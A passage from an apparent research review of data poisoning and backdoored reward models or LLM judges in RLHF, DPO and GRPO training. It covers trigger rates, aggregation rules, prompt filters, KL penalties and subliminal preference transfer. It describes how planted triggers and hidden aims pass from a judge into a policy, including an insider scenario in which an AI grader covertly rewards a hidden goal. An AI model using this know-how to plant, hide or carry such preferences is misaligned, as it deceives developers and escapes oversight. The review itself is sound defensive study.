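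The direct fix is to subtract the group's average without dividing by its standard deviation, as a variant called Dr.GRPO does. In the simplified model, the easier reward then loses whenever its relative weight is below the success rate of the main task, so a small weight offers protection again. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) drops the division for a different reason, which is that dividing biases updates towards prompts whose answers get similar scores. Dropping the division only restores the dilution, though, and with equal weights Dr.GRPO also collapsed in the minus-sign experiment.

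Ichihara and colleagues instead rescale each reward separately before adding them. Their Llama model then kept its accuracy, and GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations to the untrained model's 69% of the time, up from 36% with ordinary GRPO. Against a backdoor, this rescaling caps a huge bonus on one answer in eight at 2.6, but it also enlarges a tiny bonus to 2.6 if the backdoored judge scores the other seven answers alike. The clean judges still contribute nothing when they score the answers as tied.

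### How often judges give tied scores

Language-model judges often produce ties. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured ties while training small models on medical and scientific questions, with eight answers per group. The judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the weighted results became the reward. In the most common setup, where the judge gave a separate true-or-false verdict on each criterion, 26% to 38% of pairs of answers had identical rewards, and all eight answers had the same reward in 2.6% to 8.4% of groups. With other ways of asking for the verdicts, ties reached as many as 69% of pairs and 39% of groups.

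Complete cancellation requires every clean judge to give tied scores in the same group. If four judges each had an 8.4% chance of this and the chances were independent, it would happen in about one group in 20,000. They are unlikely to be independent, because an easy prompt can produce eight answers that satisfy every criterion and a very hard one can produce eight failures. If the judges always tied together, the rate would be 8.4%. The true rate for a panel lies between these two figures, and these measurements aren't enough to narrow it further. An attacker would also need the answer with the target behaviour to tie with the others, which is plausible for neutral praise and much less so for obvious harm.

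Partial ties are far more frequent. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge that used only about 20 distinct values and gave 67% of pairs the same score. With four candidates, the top answer tied with at least one other in 99% of cases. Even a small bonus would decide which of the tied answers came first. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a judge whose score is constant within a group has no effect on the ranking under GRPO, and shows that a judge with nearly constant scores has almost no effect. A clean judge that gives almost everything 9 out of 10 therefore adds little protection, even though it counts towards n.

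Finer rating scales reduce ties. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, ratings from 0 to 10 produced fewer tied pairs than true-or-false verdicts in all eight comparisons. Asking a judge to compare two answers directly can also help. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good* reports that on 3,662 pairs with tied scores but a real difference in quality, a judge comparing the answers directly chose one 98% of the time and was right in 79% of cases.

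### Medians, minimums and penalties for disagreement

A developer who distrusts the mean can combine the scores in other ways. The table below shows three answers to a triggered purchasing prompt. The clean judges' averages are 0.70 for the product comparison, 0.60 for the clumsy praise and 0.65 for the skilful praise, so a panel of only clean judges would rank the comparison first. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest scores, and the last column subtracts five times the variance of the five scores from their mean.

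| Answer | Clean judges | Backdoored judge | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Minimum | Mean less 5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product comparison | 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Clumsy praise | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Skilful praise | 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The mean ranks both kinds of praise above the comparison. The median and the trimmed mean rank only the skilful praise above it, and the clean judges disagree about that praise. With four clean scores and one from the backdoored judge, the median always lies between the two middle clean scores, and the backdoored judge's score determines where. For the skilful praise, the median can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8. If the two middle clean scores are equal, the backdoored judge cannot change the median.

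The median's breakdown point is one half, so at least three of five judges must be corrupt to move it arbitrarily far. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) combined several predictions of a robot's next movement, some of them based on corrupted input. Over 53,704 time steps in which few enough predictions were corrupt for the median's guarantee to apply, the median never left the range of the clean predictions, whereas the mean left it in 81% to 93% of those steps. Staying within the clean range is useful only if that range is narrow.

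Honest reward models can disagree widely. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten on the same data, and the variance of their scores ranged from 3 to 14. If four clean judges' scores follow a bell curve with a variance of 3, the middle two are about one point apart on average, so a backdoored fifth judge can move the median by about that much. The same judge could move an average of scores clipped to two standard deviations either side of the centre by about 1.4 points, so the median is only slightly better.

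GRPO can also enlarge this remaining influence. Suppose four clean judges differ only in strictness, so that one gives every answer in a group 0.5 and the others give every answer 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. If a backdoored judge gives the target answer 1 and the rest 0, the median is 0.7 for the target answer and 0.6 for the rest, and rescaling turns the difference into 2.6. Subtracting each judge's own group average before taking the median would prevent this, because all four clean scores would then be zero.

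Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking a median of the reward functions estimated from each human rater's choices. Under certain assumptions about the data and the available policies, a rater then gains little by lying. They also prove that without such assumptions, with k raters, any method that makes lying pointless can do k times worse than the best policy. This kind of guarantee limits what an attacker gains by exaggerating, but a judge that consistently prefers the target behaviour still has influence.

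Taking the minimum score gives every judge a veto. This works well against a judge that can only raise scores, because one clean judge's low score is enough to block the bonus. But the backdoored judge has a veto too, and in the table its score of 0.4 pushes the product comparison below the clumsy praise. It could give a zero to every answer without the target behaviour, and four clean judges could not raise the result. Li and colleagues tried the minimum in their minus-sign experiment, where correct positive answers then received no reward. Qwen3-1.7B solved 39% of the problems instead of 48%, and Qwen3-4B fell from 63% to 5%. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that raters can also manipulate a method that maximizes the outcome for the worst-off rater.

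Subtracting a penalty for disagreement is a compromise between the mean and the minimum. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives all three rules from one formula with different degrees of pessimism. No pessimism gives the mean, unlimited pessimism gives the minimum, and moderate pessimism gives the mean minus a multiple of the variance if the scores follow a bell curve. In the table, the penalty rule is the only one that ranks the product comparison first, but with a multiplier of 1 instead of 5 it would have ranked that answer last. The backdoored judge can also exploit the penalty by creating disagreement. If it gave the comparison 0 instead of 0.4, that answer's reward would drop from 0.55 to 0.15, far below the reward for either kind of praise.

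A developer who has good reason to trust one judge need not weight them all equally. Li and colleagues propose choosing a main reward and counting the additional rewards only when the answer satisfies it. With correctness as the main reward and brevity as the extra, Qwen3-4B solved 58% of the problems, compared with 22% when the two were averaged. They choose the main reward by training briefly on each reward alone and taking the one that moves the policy least, measured by KL per token. This picked correctness in every experiment, but it would be a poor test for a backdoor, because a rare trigger adds almost nothing to the average KL. If the test selected the backdoored judge, any answer without the target behaviour could receive no reward, however highly the other judges scored it.

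## Experiments in which poisoned rewards trained a model

The calculations do not show how easily a planted preference passes from poisoned data to the judge, and then from the judge to the policy. In the early experiments, an attacker could get the preference into the judge much more easily than from the judge into the policy.

Those experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and their models had at most 13 billion parameters, small by current standards. BadGPT (2023) was among the first. According to *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), an artificial word in BadGPT's training prompts made the reward model give high scores to wrong sentiment labels, and the language model trained on those scores then made the same mistakes when the word appeared.

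### How much more poison the policy needed

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, by Rando and Tramèr, measures the gap between the two stages most clearly. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and about 42,500 human comparisons of harmless and harmful answers. In a small share of these comparisons, they added the word "SUDO" to the prompt and swapped the labels.

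With 0.5% of the comparisons (212) poisoned and the trigger present, the 7B reward model scored the more harmful answer higher in 58% of test pairs, up from 27% without poisoning. It was as accurate as before on ordinary pairs, so a standard test would not have detected the poisoning.

Rando and Tramèr then trained policies against 7B reward models, using PPO with a KL penalty. They gave each policy 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and an unpoisoned reward model scored the answers. The backdoor appeared in the policy only when they poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, ten times the share that had corrupted the reward model. The share was about the same for 7B and 13B policies.

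| Poisoned share | Triggered pairs in which the 7B reward model prefers harm | Backdoor in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | No |
| 1% | 58% | No |
| 3% | 62% | Only with a second pass of PPO or a single narrow topic |
| 4% | 70% | No |
| 5% | 72% | Yes |
| 10% | 73% | Yes, and stronger |

The tenfold gap somewhat exaggerates the difficulty of the second stage. A reward model that scores the harmful answer higher in 58% of pairs is close to chance. It no longer penalizes harmful answers, but it favors them only slightly on average, so the policy gets a weak training signal. Still, the reward model barely changed between 4% and 5% poisoning, while the policy went from apparently safe to backdoored.

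Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF tolerates wrong labels because human annotators often disagree. They also point out that an annotator can mislabel the reward model's training examples, but not the new answers that the policy writes during PPO. Extra poison helps the attacker in two ways. It strengthens the reward model's preference for harm, and it gives the policy more triggered prompts to train on. The second effect depends on the developer using the same prompts for reward-model training and PPO, as in the experiment.

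With 3% poison, the attack failed after one pass through the prompts and succeeded after two, although the backdoor was weaker than with 5% poison and one pass. Two passes at 3% contain about 2,550 triggered prompts, compared with about 2,130 in one pass at 5%, and Rando and Tramèr conclude that the share of triggered prompts matters more than their number. But the reward model with 5% poison also preferred harmful responses more often, so it probably gave them a larger bonus.

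Another comparison suggests that a badly poisoned judge isn't enough by itself to backdoor the policy. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned the 3% of conversations with the most harmful answers, instead of a random 3%, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 71% of triggered pairs, almost as often as with 5% random poison. Yet this selection did not make the attack on the policy more efficient, according to *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024). The policy probably still saw too few triggered prompts.

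Pathmanathan and colleagues found a similar threshold without a separate reward model, which suggests that the reward model isn't the source of this robustness. They used DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. They poisoned the same dataset and trained Llama 2 7B on it for five passes. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. Random poisoning gave a rating of 2.2 with 1% poison and 3.4 with 4%. When the team used a cleanly trained copy of the model to choose the most influential examples, 0.5% poison was enough for a rating of 3.4. The 5% threshold therefore depends on how the attacker chooses examples and how long training lasts, so developers can't rely on it as a safety margin.

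### A precise backdoor in the judge, a blurred one in the policy

*RLHFPoison* used an attack called RankPoison to flip 5% of the labels in a safety dataset, and trained a LLaMA-7B policy with PPO and a KL penalty. The trigger, "How", made only a 16-point difference to how often the poisoned policy gave longer answers than the baseline.

The reward model had learned a much cleaner distinction:

| | Baseline | RankPoison |
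|---|---|---|
| Reward model prefers the longer answer, with trigger | 33% | 65% |
| Reward model prefers the longer answer, without trigger | 44% | 44% |
| Policy's average answer, with trigger | 65 tokens | 81 tokens |
| Policy's average answer, without trigger | 62 tokens | 71 tokens |

On prompts without the trigger, the reward model's preference for length hardly changed, but the policy's answers grew by nine tokens, more than half the increase on triggered prompts. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, and the trigger "How" is a weak signal, since people can ask nearly the same question without it. This spillover makes the attack harder to hide, but a developer who tests only the judge can underestimate the change in the policy's ordinary behaviour.

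The safety results also differed between the reward model and the policy. Without the trigger, the reward model distinguished safe from harmful answers as well as the baseline did, but the policy's share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 14%. With the trigger, the reward model's accuracy on safety fell from 71% to 60%, but only 3% of the policy's answers were harmful.

A stronger preference in the reward model did not reliably produce a stronger one in the policy. Flipping labels on randomly chosen examples that favoured the attack raised the rate at which the reward model preferred longer triggered answers from 33% to 59%, but the policy's answers grew by only two tokens. In a version of the attack without a trigger, the reward model that most often preferred longer answers, after one pass of training, produced the policy with the shortest answers. Longer PPO training did strengthen the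 attack, as it had in Rando and Tramèr's experiments.

### Repeatedly choosing the best of 32 answers

Baumgärtner and colleagues trained their policy without PPO. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model chose the best, and the policy learned to imitate the chosen answers. The policy was the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 XXL, and the reward model was a 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5. The attack aimed to make the policy praise or criticize a target, such as Coca Cola or refugees, whatever the prompt, so it used no trigger.

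The experiments covered six targets, two sentiments and two datasets, 24 combinations in all. About 1% of the preference pairs were poisoned in one dataset and nearly 5% in the other. Averaged over both datasets, the poisoned reward models scored an answer with the planted opinion higher than the dataset's own preferred answer in about 89% of pairs. In the trained policy, the attack succeeded in 18 of the 24 combinations, where success meant that the share of prompts on which the planted opinion appeared showed a rising trend and was at least 10% after three rounds. In ten of the combinations, all with positive sentiment, the planted opinion appeared on at least 95% of prompts. In five others, all with negative sentiment, the share stayed at 3% or less.

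These percentages count only the answer that the poisoned reward model ranked first, so they can overstate how often a user would see the planted opinion. If the reward model always ranks that opinion first, and only 9% of ordinary answers contain it, the best of 32 answers will contain it about 95% of the time. The share of ordinary answers containing it was probably higher than 9% in many cases, because each round trained the policy on the previous round's winners.

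Selecting the best of 32 answers also requires a stronger preference from the judge than a pairwise test does, because the planted answer has to beat 31 others. If each comparison were independent, a reward model that favoured the planted answer 80% of the time would rank it first only once in a thousand tries, and one that favoured it 95% of the time would do so about once in five. Real comparisons aren't independent, so these estimates are too low, but they show why an apparently successful attack on the judge can fail to carry over to the policy. In these experiments, the attack nearly always needed a reward model that preferred the planted answer in at least 83% of pairs.

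The policy's starting point also mattered. The poisoned answers were in the supervised fine-tuning data too, so the policy had already been trained on them before it was trained with the reward model. Every attack succeeded when more than 5.3% of the fine-tuned model's answers contained the planted opinion. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably succeed only if the clean language model already mentions the target that often. But the 5.3% threshold was observed in just 24 combinations, and a more consistent judge could succeed from a much lower starting rate. If the policy imitated the winning answers perfectly, a judge that always ranked the planted opinion first could raise its share of answers from 0.1% to 3% after one round, 64% after two and nearly 100% after three.

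When a clean reward model re-ranked the same answers, it seldom ranked one with the planted opinion first until most of the answers contained it. The team therefore recommends separate data sources for supervised fine-tuning and for the reward model. Separate sources help most if the clean model gives the planted answers low scores. On one dataset, clean reward models scored the planted answer above the original in only 22% of pairs, but on the other they did so in 65%, perhaps because a capable language model had written the planted answers and Reddit users had written the originals.

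### Two honest graders and one with a hidden aim

A more recent experiment is closer to current practice because it uses GRPO and a language model as a judge. In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) imagined an insider at an AI company who can edit the training prompts and a grader's instructions. The insider could be an employee or an AI system that the company uses as a judge. The training was officially meant to shorten a model's answers, but its hidden aim was to make the model fond of either turkeys or the United Kingdom.

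The policy was Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and three graders scored them. One was a program that measured length, and another was a language model that checked whether an answer was coherent and addressed the prompt. The third, also a language model, had instructions to score answers only on their attitude to the target, from −1 for hostility to +1 for enthusiastic praise, with 0 for answers that didn't mention the target. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.03.

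The grader could reward praise only if the target came up, so the team replaced some of the 500 training prompts with ones that invited it, such as a request for the best brand of British shortbread. With 25% of the prompts replaced, the attack worked for both targets. The model chose the target over an alternative in about 20% of 50 comparison questions before training, and in more than 40% after 120 training steps. When asked to name its favourite animal or country in one word, the model answered turkeys more often than before, but not the United Kingdom.

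The effect is real but modest. The rise from 20% to 40% on 50 questions is ten more answers in the target's favour, and the training settings list a single random seed. The attack was also less stealthy than the team intended. They wanted the model to keep its general abilities, but its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. Training for very short answers may account for part of that drop, since models do better on the test when they work through each problem.

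The two honest graders did not stop the third because neither penalized praise for turkeys. The length program ignored content. The coherence grader was instructed not to judge whether an answer was correct, so a false but well-written compliment could get full marks. In the earlier calculation, this means the objection c was zero for both honest graders. A grader that checked whether the praise was justified might have behaved differently, but the experiment didn't include one.

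GRPO may have strengthened the training toward the hidden aim. The length program gave full marks to every answer below a set limit, so once the policy had learned to be brief, the answers in many groups probably tied on length, and most would have been coherent too. GRPO's rescaling would then have cancelled the dilution from the honest graders. If only one answer in a group of 16 praised the target, its rescaled score would have been about 3.9.

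Draganov and colleagues built this arrangement to show that a reward can teach an official goal and a hidden one at the same time. They did not test whether extra judges protect a policy. They also used no trigger, so the experiment concerns a hidden preference.

### Filtering the training prompts

The same team tried to remove the poisoned prompts before training. For one filter, they asked GPT-5-mini to find suspicious themes and then flag the prompts that matched them. Another filter looked for words that were unusually common compared with a clean dataset, and a third looked for clusters of prompts with unusual meanings. As a control, the team also deleted 10% of the prompts at random.

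The results for the United Kingdom, with 25% poisoned prompts, show why the filters' apparent success is hard to interpret:

| Filter | Poisoned prompts removed | Clean prompts removed | Trained model chooses the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 7% | 11% | 31% |
| Language model | 7% | 3% | 14% |
| Word frequency | 11% | 1% | 31% |
| Clusters of meaning | 6% | 0% | 37% |

After every filter, the model's preference for the UK was below the 40% that counted as a successful attack. Random deletion had the same result, although it left the share of poisoned prompts almost unchanged and should have made little difference. The filter based on a language model brought the figure below the untrained model's 20%, even though it removed only 7% of the poison. Draganov and colleagues conclude that chance differences between training runs could explain the apparent protection. Testing this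 would require repeating each run several times with different random seeds.

When the team instead took the poisoned prompts from an ordinary instruction dataset, the run with the language-model filter again had the lowest preference for the UK, at 14%. But its MMLU-Pro score was only 19%, compared with about 50% for the runs with the other filters. The model may have lost its preference simply because training had damaged it.

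The turkey results are more encouraging. The filter that looks for clusters of prompts with similar meanings removed 68% of the poisoned prompts and only 1% of the clean ones, which would reduce the poisoned share from 25% to about 10%. Judged by the trained model's behavior, all three filters also did better than random deletion. Ordinary prompts rarely mention turkeys, so a batch of prompts about them stands out, whereas the UK comes up often enough to hide the extra prompts.

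A filter that flags anything unusual can also remove material the developer needs. The team set the word-frequency filter to flag 10% of clean prompts, but it flagged 78% of a clean set of harmful requests, of the kind developers use to teach a model to refuse. *RLHFPoison* reports a different drawback of deleting the 5% of preference pairs that its reward model fit worst. In its attack without a trigger, the deletion shortened the policy's answers from 86 tokens to 77, still well above the baseline of 63, but raised the share of harmful answers from 10% to 12%.

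Filtering prompts does not repair a compromised judge, which can still reward praise of its target on any ordinary prompt where the target comes up. Prompts also need checking even when the judge is not compromised. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, a program checked every answer by fixed rules, but 200 poisoned prompts, about 2% of the training data, still raised the share of harmful answers to triggered prompts from 9–25% to 60–76%.

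### Whether the KL penalty or extra judges made a difference

Most of these experiments used a KL penalty, but none measured its effect on the attack. Rando and Tramèr adjusted its weight to stop their policies from producing garbled text. *RLHFPoison* kept the default weight of its training software, and Draganov and colleagues used 0.03 throughout. Baumgärtner and colleagues describe no KL penalty, but choosing the best of 32 answers can move an ideal policy by at most about 2.5 nats per round. The gap between judge and policy could equally come from short training, weak bonuses or too few triggered prompts, so it is not evidence that the penalty works.

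The KL penalty in *Insider Training* was probably too weak to matter much. If the reward was the average of the three scores, strong praise earned a third of a point more than no mention. With β at 0.03, that difference would multiply the odds of such praise by about 67,000 under the optimal policy, and GRPO could increase this further. The measured change was far smaller, which suggests that the length of training limited the damage more than the penalty did, or that praise learned on the training prompts carried over only partly to the test questions.

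Pathmanathan and colleagues varied β in DPO experiments with a triggered backdoor. They trained Llama 2 7B with 4% and 5% of the preference labels poisoned, and found that a lower β made the model more vulnerable. This agrees with the calculation, because β in DPO also limits how far the policy moves from its reference model. But DPO learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs, while a policy trained on a judge's scores keeps generating new answers and can receive the bonus each time. The result supports the expected direction of the effect, but doesn't show how large β would have to be against a backdoored judge or how much honest improvement would be lost.

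Brief searches in October 2026 found no experiment that trained policies with different values of β against a separate judge containing the same triggered backdoor. One may exist, but not in the best-known attack papers.

A KL term can carry a backdoor into a model if it pulls the model towards a backdoored one. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to their tokens. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) reports that a backdoor in the teacher usually reached the student sooner when the KL term covered several likely tokens at each step than when it covered only the token the student had written. This finding is not evidence about a KL penalty that keeps a policy near a clean reference model.

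The number of judges has received even less attention as a defence. The four attack studies with a separate judge did not vary the number, and *Insider Training* used the same three graders in all its reinforcement learning runs. Draganov and colleagues list a 2025 proposal by Haider and colleagues, which uses a consensus-based reward to counter malicious feedback, among defences that use ensembles. They studied filters instead, partly because training an ensemble is expensive and disrupts a developer's established procedures.

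## Experiments on hidden preferences carried by a judge's scores

In the experiments described so far, the policy's training answers openly showed the behaviour that the judge rewarded. A judge that favoured turkeys, for example, could reward the policy only for writing about turkeys. A judge may also pass a preference to the policy through answers that have no visible connection to that preference. Filters would then detect nothing suspicious in the answers, and clean judges on the same panel would not score them lower for it.

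The idea comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In their experiment, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes it, they told one language model to show a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes acquired the trait, although the data never mentioned it. Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) notes that Cloud's team thought both models had to share a base model, although later work has found weak transfer between different ones.

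*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested a biased judge that chose between training examples instead of writing them. A neutral model wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A copy of that model, acting as the judge, calculated how much an instruction to love an animal raised the probability of each sequence. The team then trained the neutral model to prefer the sequence with the largest rise over the one with the smallest. For cats and lions, this increased the model's preference for the judge's animal, and swapping the labels reduced it. The effect was weaker for pandas. But the model learned from a fixed set of pairs, and the team had subtracted a neutral judge's scores, so little except the bias remained in the scores used to choose the pairs.

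In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a preference also survives in ordinary GRPO, where the policy keeps writing new answers and the judge's full score is the reward.

### A judge for meaningless lists

The policy was either Llama-3.2-1B or Qwen3-1.7B, both small open models. It wrote lists of invented words or lists of numbers with two decimal places. Each run lasted 80 steps, with 256 lists per step in groups of eight. The rules excluded the names of the animals under study, and a list that broke the rules got the lowest score in its group. The judge was a copy of the same model, given a preference for one animal by either an instruction ("You love elephants") or fine-tuning on 400 examples.

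The judge scored each list by the log-probability it gave to that list, so a list did well if the judge would have been likely to write it. This number contains far more detail than a written grade from 1 to 10. Kim and Choi found that some of this detail was unnecessary. When they replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values in the same order, the effect stayed about the same in both cases they tried. A written grade would still lose much of that order, because it would give many lists the same score. Magistrali and colleagues made only a preliminary attempt with judges that answer in text, so it is unclear how far these results apply to such judges.

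### Measuring the shift with paired runs

Training on such lists changes a policy's opinions about animals for many reasons unrelated to the judge's preference. Kim and Choi therefore trained a pair of policies in each experiment. Both started from the same weights and saw the same prompts, but their judges preferred different animals, for example sloths and lemurs. Before and after training, they measured each policy's preference margin, the log-probability of "sloth" minus that of "lemur", averaged over 40 questions about favourite animals. The transfer, S, is half the difference between the two policies' changes in this margin.

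In one set of eight pairs, the margin fell by 0.59 under the sloth judge and by 0.77 under the lemur judge, so S was 0.09. Both policies shifted towards lemurs, but the shift was smaller under the sloth judge. A positive S therefore doesn't mean that the policy's preference for the judge's animal increased during training.

The two policies, two ways of making the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals give 48 combinations, which the paper calls cells. Kim and Choi excluded two because the untrained policy broke the list rules more than half the time. They ran between 8 and 28 pairs in each of the other 46. They detected transfer in 17 cells at a 5% false-discovery rate, which should keep false findings to about one in twenty, and also accepted an eighteenth cell at 5.6%. The policy moved in the judge's direction in all 18 cells, six of which used numbers.

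A more cautious statistical correction, which allows for any dependence between cells, reduces the count from eighteen to ten. However, additional pairs were run in 35 of the cells and gave a positive average in 27, which would be unlikely if there were no effect. None of the 2.6 million recorded number lists contained an animal's name. One of the eighteen cells did have a leak, because the policy wrote words such as "squishy" and "slithery" early in training and the slug-loving judge favoured them. The other seventeen findings do not depend on that cell.

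The shifts are very small. The average S in the eighteen cells was 0.035, so the ratio between the two names' probabilities differed by a factor of about 1.07 between paired policies. If one policy gave both names equal probability, its partner would split that probability about 51.7 to 48.3. The average over all 46 cells corresponds to a factor of 1.03. When the researchers sampled answers in twelve cells, the paired policies differed in their choice of animal in two of them, by about one and two percentage points. Neither difference remained significant after correcting for the twelve tests.

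### How a list can change an unrelated preference

The same weights produce the lists and the answers about animals, so an update that makes one list more likely also changes the preference margin slightly. For a single small step, Kim and Choi approximate the change in the margin B as

ΔB ≈ η Σ A(c) · k(c)

The sum runs over the lists c in the batch, and η is the learning rate. A is the list's score after GRPO's rescaling, and k measures how much the margin rises when that list becomes more likely. Replacing A with d, half the difference between the two judges' rescaled scores for the same list, gives the change in S. If the sloth judge favours a list more than the lemur judge does, the update increases S when k is positive for that list and reduces S when k is negative. Most of what the judges agree on cancels out, and they agree on nearly everything, since the animal accounts for only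 0.4% to 4% of their effect on the scores.

In the formula's first step, which the paper calls emission, the animal must affect the judge's scores by more than the usual variation between judges with the same animal. The paper found emission in 45 of the 46 cells. With invented words, judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, they differed in the size of the numbers they favoured.

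These habits came mostly from the animal's name being in the judge's instructions, whatever attitude the instructions expressed. A judge that hated otters moved a Qwen policy towards otters, compared with a judge that hated beavers. This shift was at least as large as the one between a judge that loved otters and a judge that loved beavers, so "preference" only loosely describes what the policy picks up.

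The judges must also disagree, in the right direction, about lists for which k is large. Kim and Choi call this absorption and measure it as the correlation between d and k. In one experiment, replacing a letter in the invented words with one found only in "otter" raised both the otter judge's relative score and k. Across 35 cells, absorption at the start of training correlated at about 0.5 with the final transfer, but the cell with the highest absorption showed no detectable transfer.

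The effect must then accumulate while the policy changes, a stage the paper calls transfer. Both k and the mix of lists change during training, and in some cells the correlation between d and k reversed. Longer training may also undo the shift. In one cell trained for 160 steps at a constant learning rate, S reached 0.10 near step 48 and fell to 0.02 by the end.

The last stage, behaviour, is a change in the policy's answers. One policy shifted strongly towards "sloth" but didn't choose sloths more often, because the shift didn't extend to the capitalized word that began its direct answers.

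This account explains the results better than it predicts them. A rule based on absorption was 57% accurate at predicting which cells would show transfer, while always predicting no transfer would have been 61% accurate.

### The KL penalty

Every run in the main experiment had a KL penalty with β = 0.04, so that penalty did not prevent transfer. The penalty was weak, since after GRPO's rescaling a score one standard deviation above the group's average could offset the penalty on 25 nats of KL. Kim and Choi set β to zero in four cells, but report only how the preference margin fluctuated during training, not whether S changed. They report no runs with a larger β.

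The preference appears to need very little movement away from the starting model. The best evidence comes from two changes to the reward in one cell. Averaging the judge's log-probability over the tokens of a list, instead of summing it, reduced the final KL from 0.91 to 0.14 and S from 0.089 to 0.033. Subtracting the starting model's log-probability gave a KL of 0.16 and an S of 0.043. These policies moved about a sixth as far but kept between a third and a half of the effect. A stronger KL penalty might not leave the same share, because it would restrict the policy differently.

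Results from other kinds of training conflict on whether a stronger penalty would help. Feng and colleagues used DPO on preference pairs selected to carry a hidden bias. The bias transferred more strongly with a larger β, and they saw no transfer with a small β. The earlier DPO result on triggered backdoors was the reverse, with a lower β leaving the model more vulnerable. However, Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each setting and reported the one that produced the strongest bias. Their comparison therefore gives the worst case at each β, which may differ from the effect of raising β alone.

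*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite for models that imitate another model's text. A moderate KL penalty suppressed much of the unwanted trait and preserved most of the intended learning. The penalty worked best early in training and was less effective when added after the trait had begun to appear. Neither study trained on a judge's scores, so the direction of the effect under GRPO is still uncertain.

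### Mixing two judges' scores

One experiment looks like a test of averaging judges, but it answers a different question. Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges of a pair and trained on

r = c + αs

Here c is the mean of the two judges' scores, and s is half the difference between the score from the policy's own judge and the score from the other judge. With α = 1, the reward is the usual score from the policy's own judge. With α = 0, both policies in the pair train on the same mean. In the two cells tested, setting α to 0 changed S from 0.073 to −0.034 and from 0.089 to 0.004, although the policies moved about as far from their starting point as before.

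The result shows that the transfer depends on the small part of the scores where the judges differ, but not that a second judge protects the policy. Two policies with identical rewards can differ only by chance, so S must be close to zero on average, whatever both have learned. The second judge also had an opposing preference, which a clean judge would not have.

A proper test would train one policy on the mean of a sloth-loving judge and a neutral one, and compare it with a policy trained on the neutral judge alone. The formula suggests that including the neutral judge would roughly halve the effect. GRPO's rescaling would not undo this reduction here, because nearly all the variation within a group comes from things the judges agree on. But the effect may not be proportional to the reward. Doubling the difference between the judges (α = 2) raised S to 0.118 in one cell and lowered it to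 0.045 in the other, and either change could be due to chance.

### Judges built on a different model

The most encouraging result for a defender came from changing the judge's underlying model. Kim and Choi had the Qwen model judge the Llama policy and the Llama model judge the Qwen policy. The judge's animal still affected its scores in 45 of 46 cells, but the judge favoured different lists than the policy's own model would have. No cell met the criterion for transfer. They also retrained eight of the successful cells with 8-billion-parameter judges from each family, and none of those 16 combinations met it either.

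Weaker tests could explain part of this, since these cells had only eight pairs of runs each and every successful cell in the main experiment had at least 16. The pooled average, which is more informative, was 0.016 with judges built on the policy's own model and 0.002 with judges from the other family (95% interval −0.001 to 0.005). Any effect remaining with the other family is therefore probably less than a third of the original, on average. With the 8-billion-parameter judges, the average fell from 0.041 to −0.007 for the policy's own family and to 0.012 for the other. The researchers had picked those eight cells for their earlier success, so some decline was likely in any case.

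Using a judge built on a different model from the policy therefore looks like a sensible precaution against this kind of transfer. The effect did not seem to return when the judge and policy shared only a developer or model family. But some cues are common to many models. In the Qwen cells with invented words, every judge gave higher scores for the letters of its animal's name, and transfer was slightly greater in the cells where this matched the policy's own tendencies. The precaution would also do nothing against a bonus for openly praising a company, because any policy that writes such praise can learn from the bonus.

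### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges whose instructions expressed a love of being rude, harsh or persuasive. The paired judges loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The policies still wrote only invented words or numbers, and the researchers measured how likely each policy was to describe itself with one adjective or the other. Each of the twelve cells had 40 pairs of runs. These were the results at step 80:

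| Judge's disposition | Llama, words | Llama, numbers | Qwen, words | Qwen, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Against the judge (−0.57) |
| Harsh | Not detected | Not detected | With the judge (+0.95) | With the judge (+0.62) |
| Persuasive | Not detected | With the judge (+0.51) | With the judge (+0.42) | Against the judge (−0.41) |

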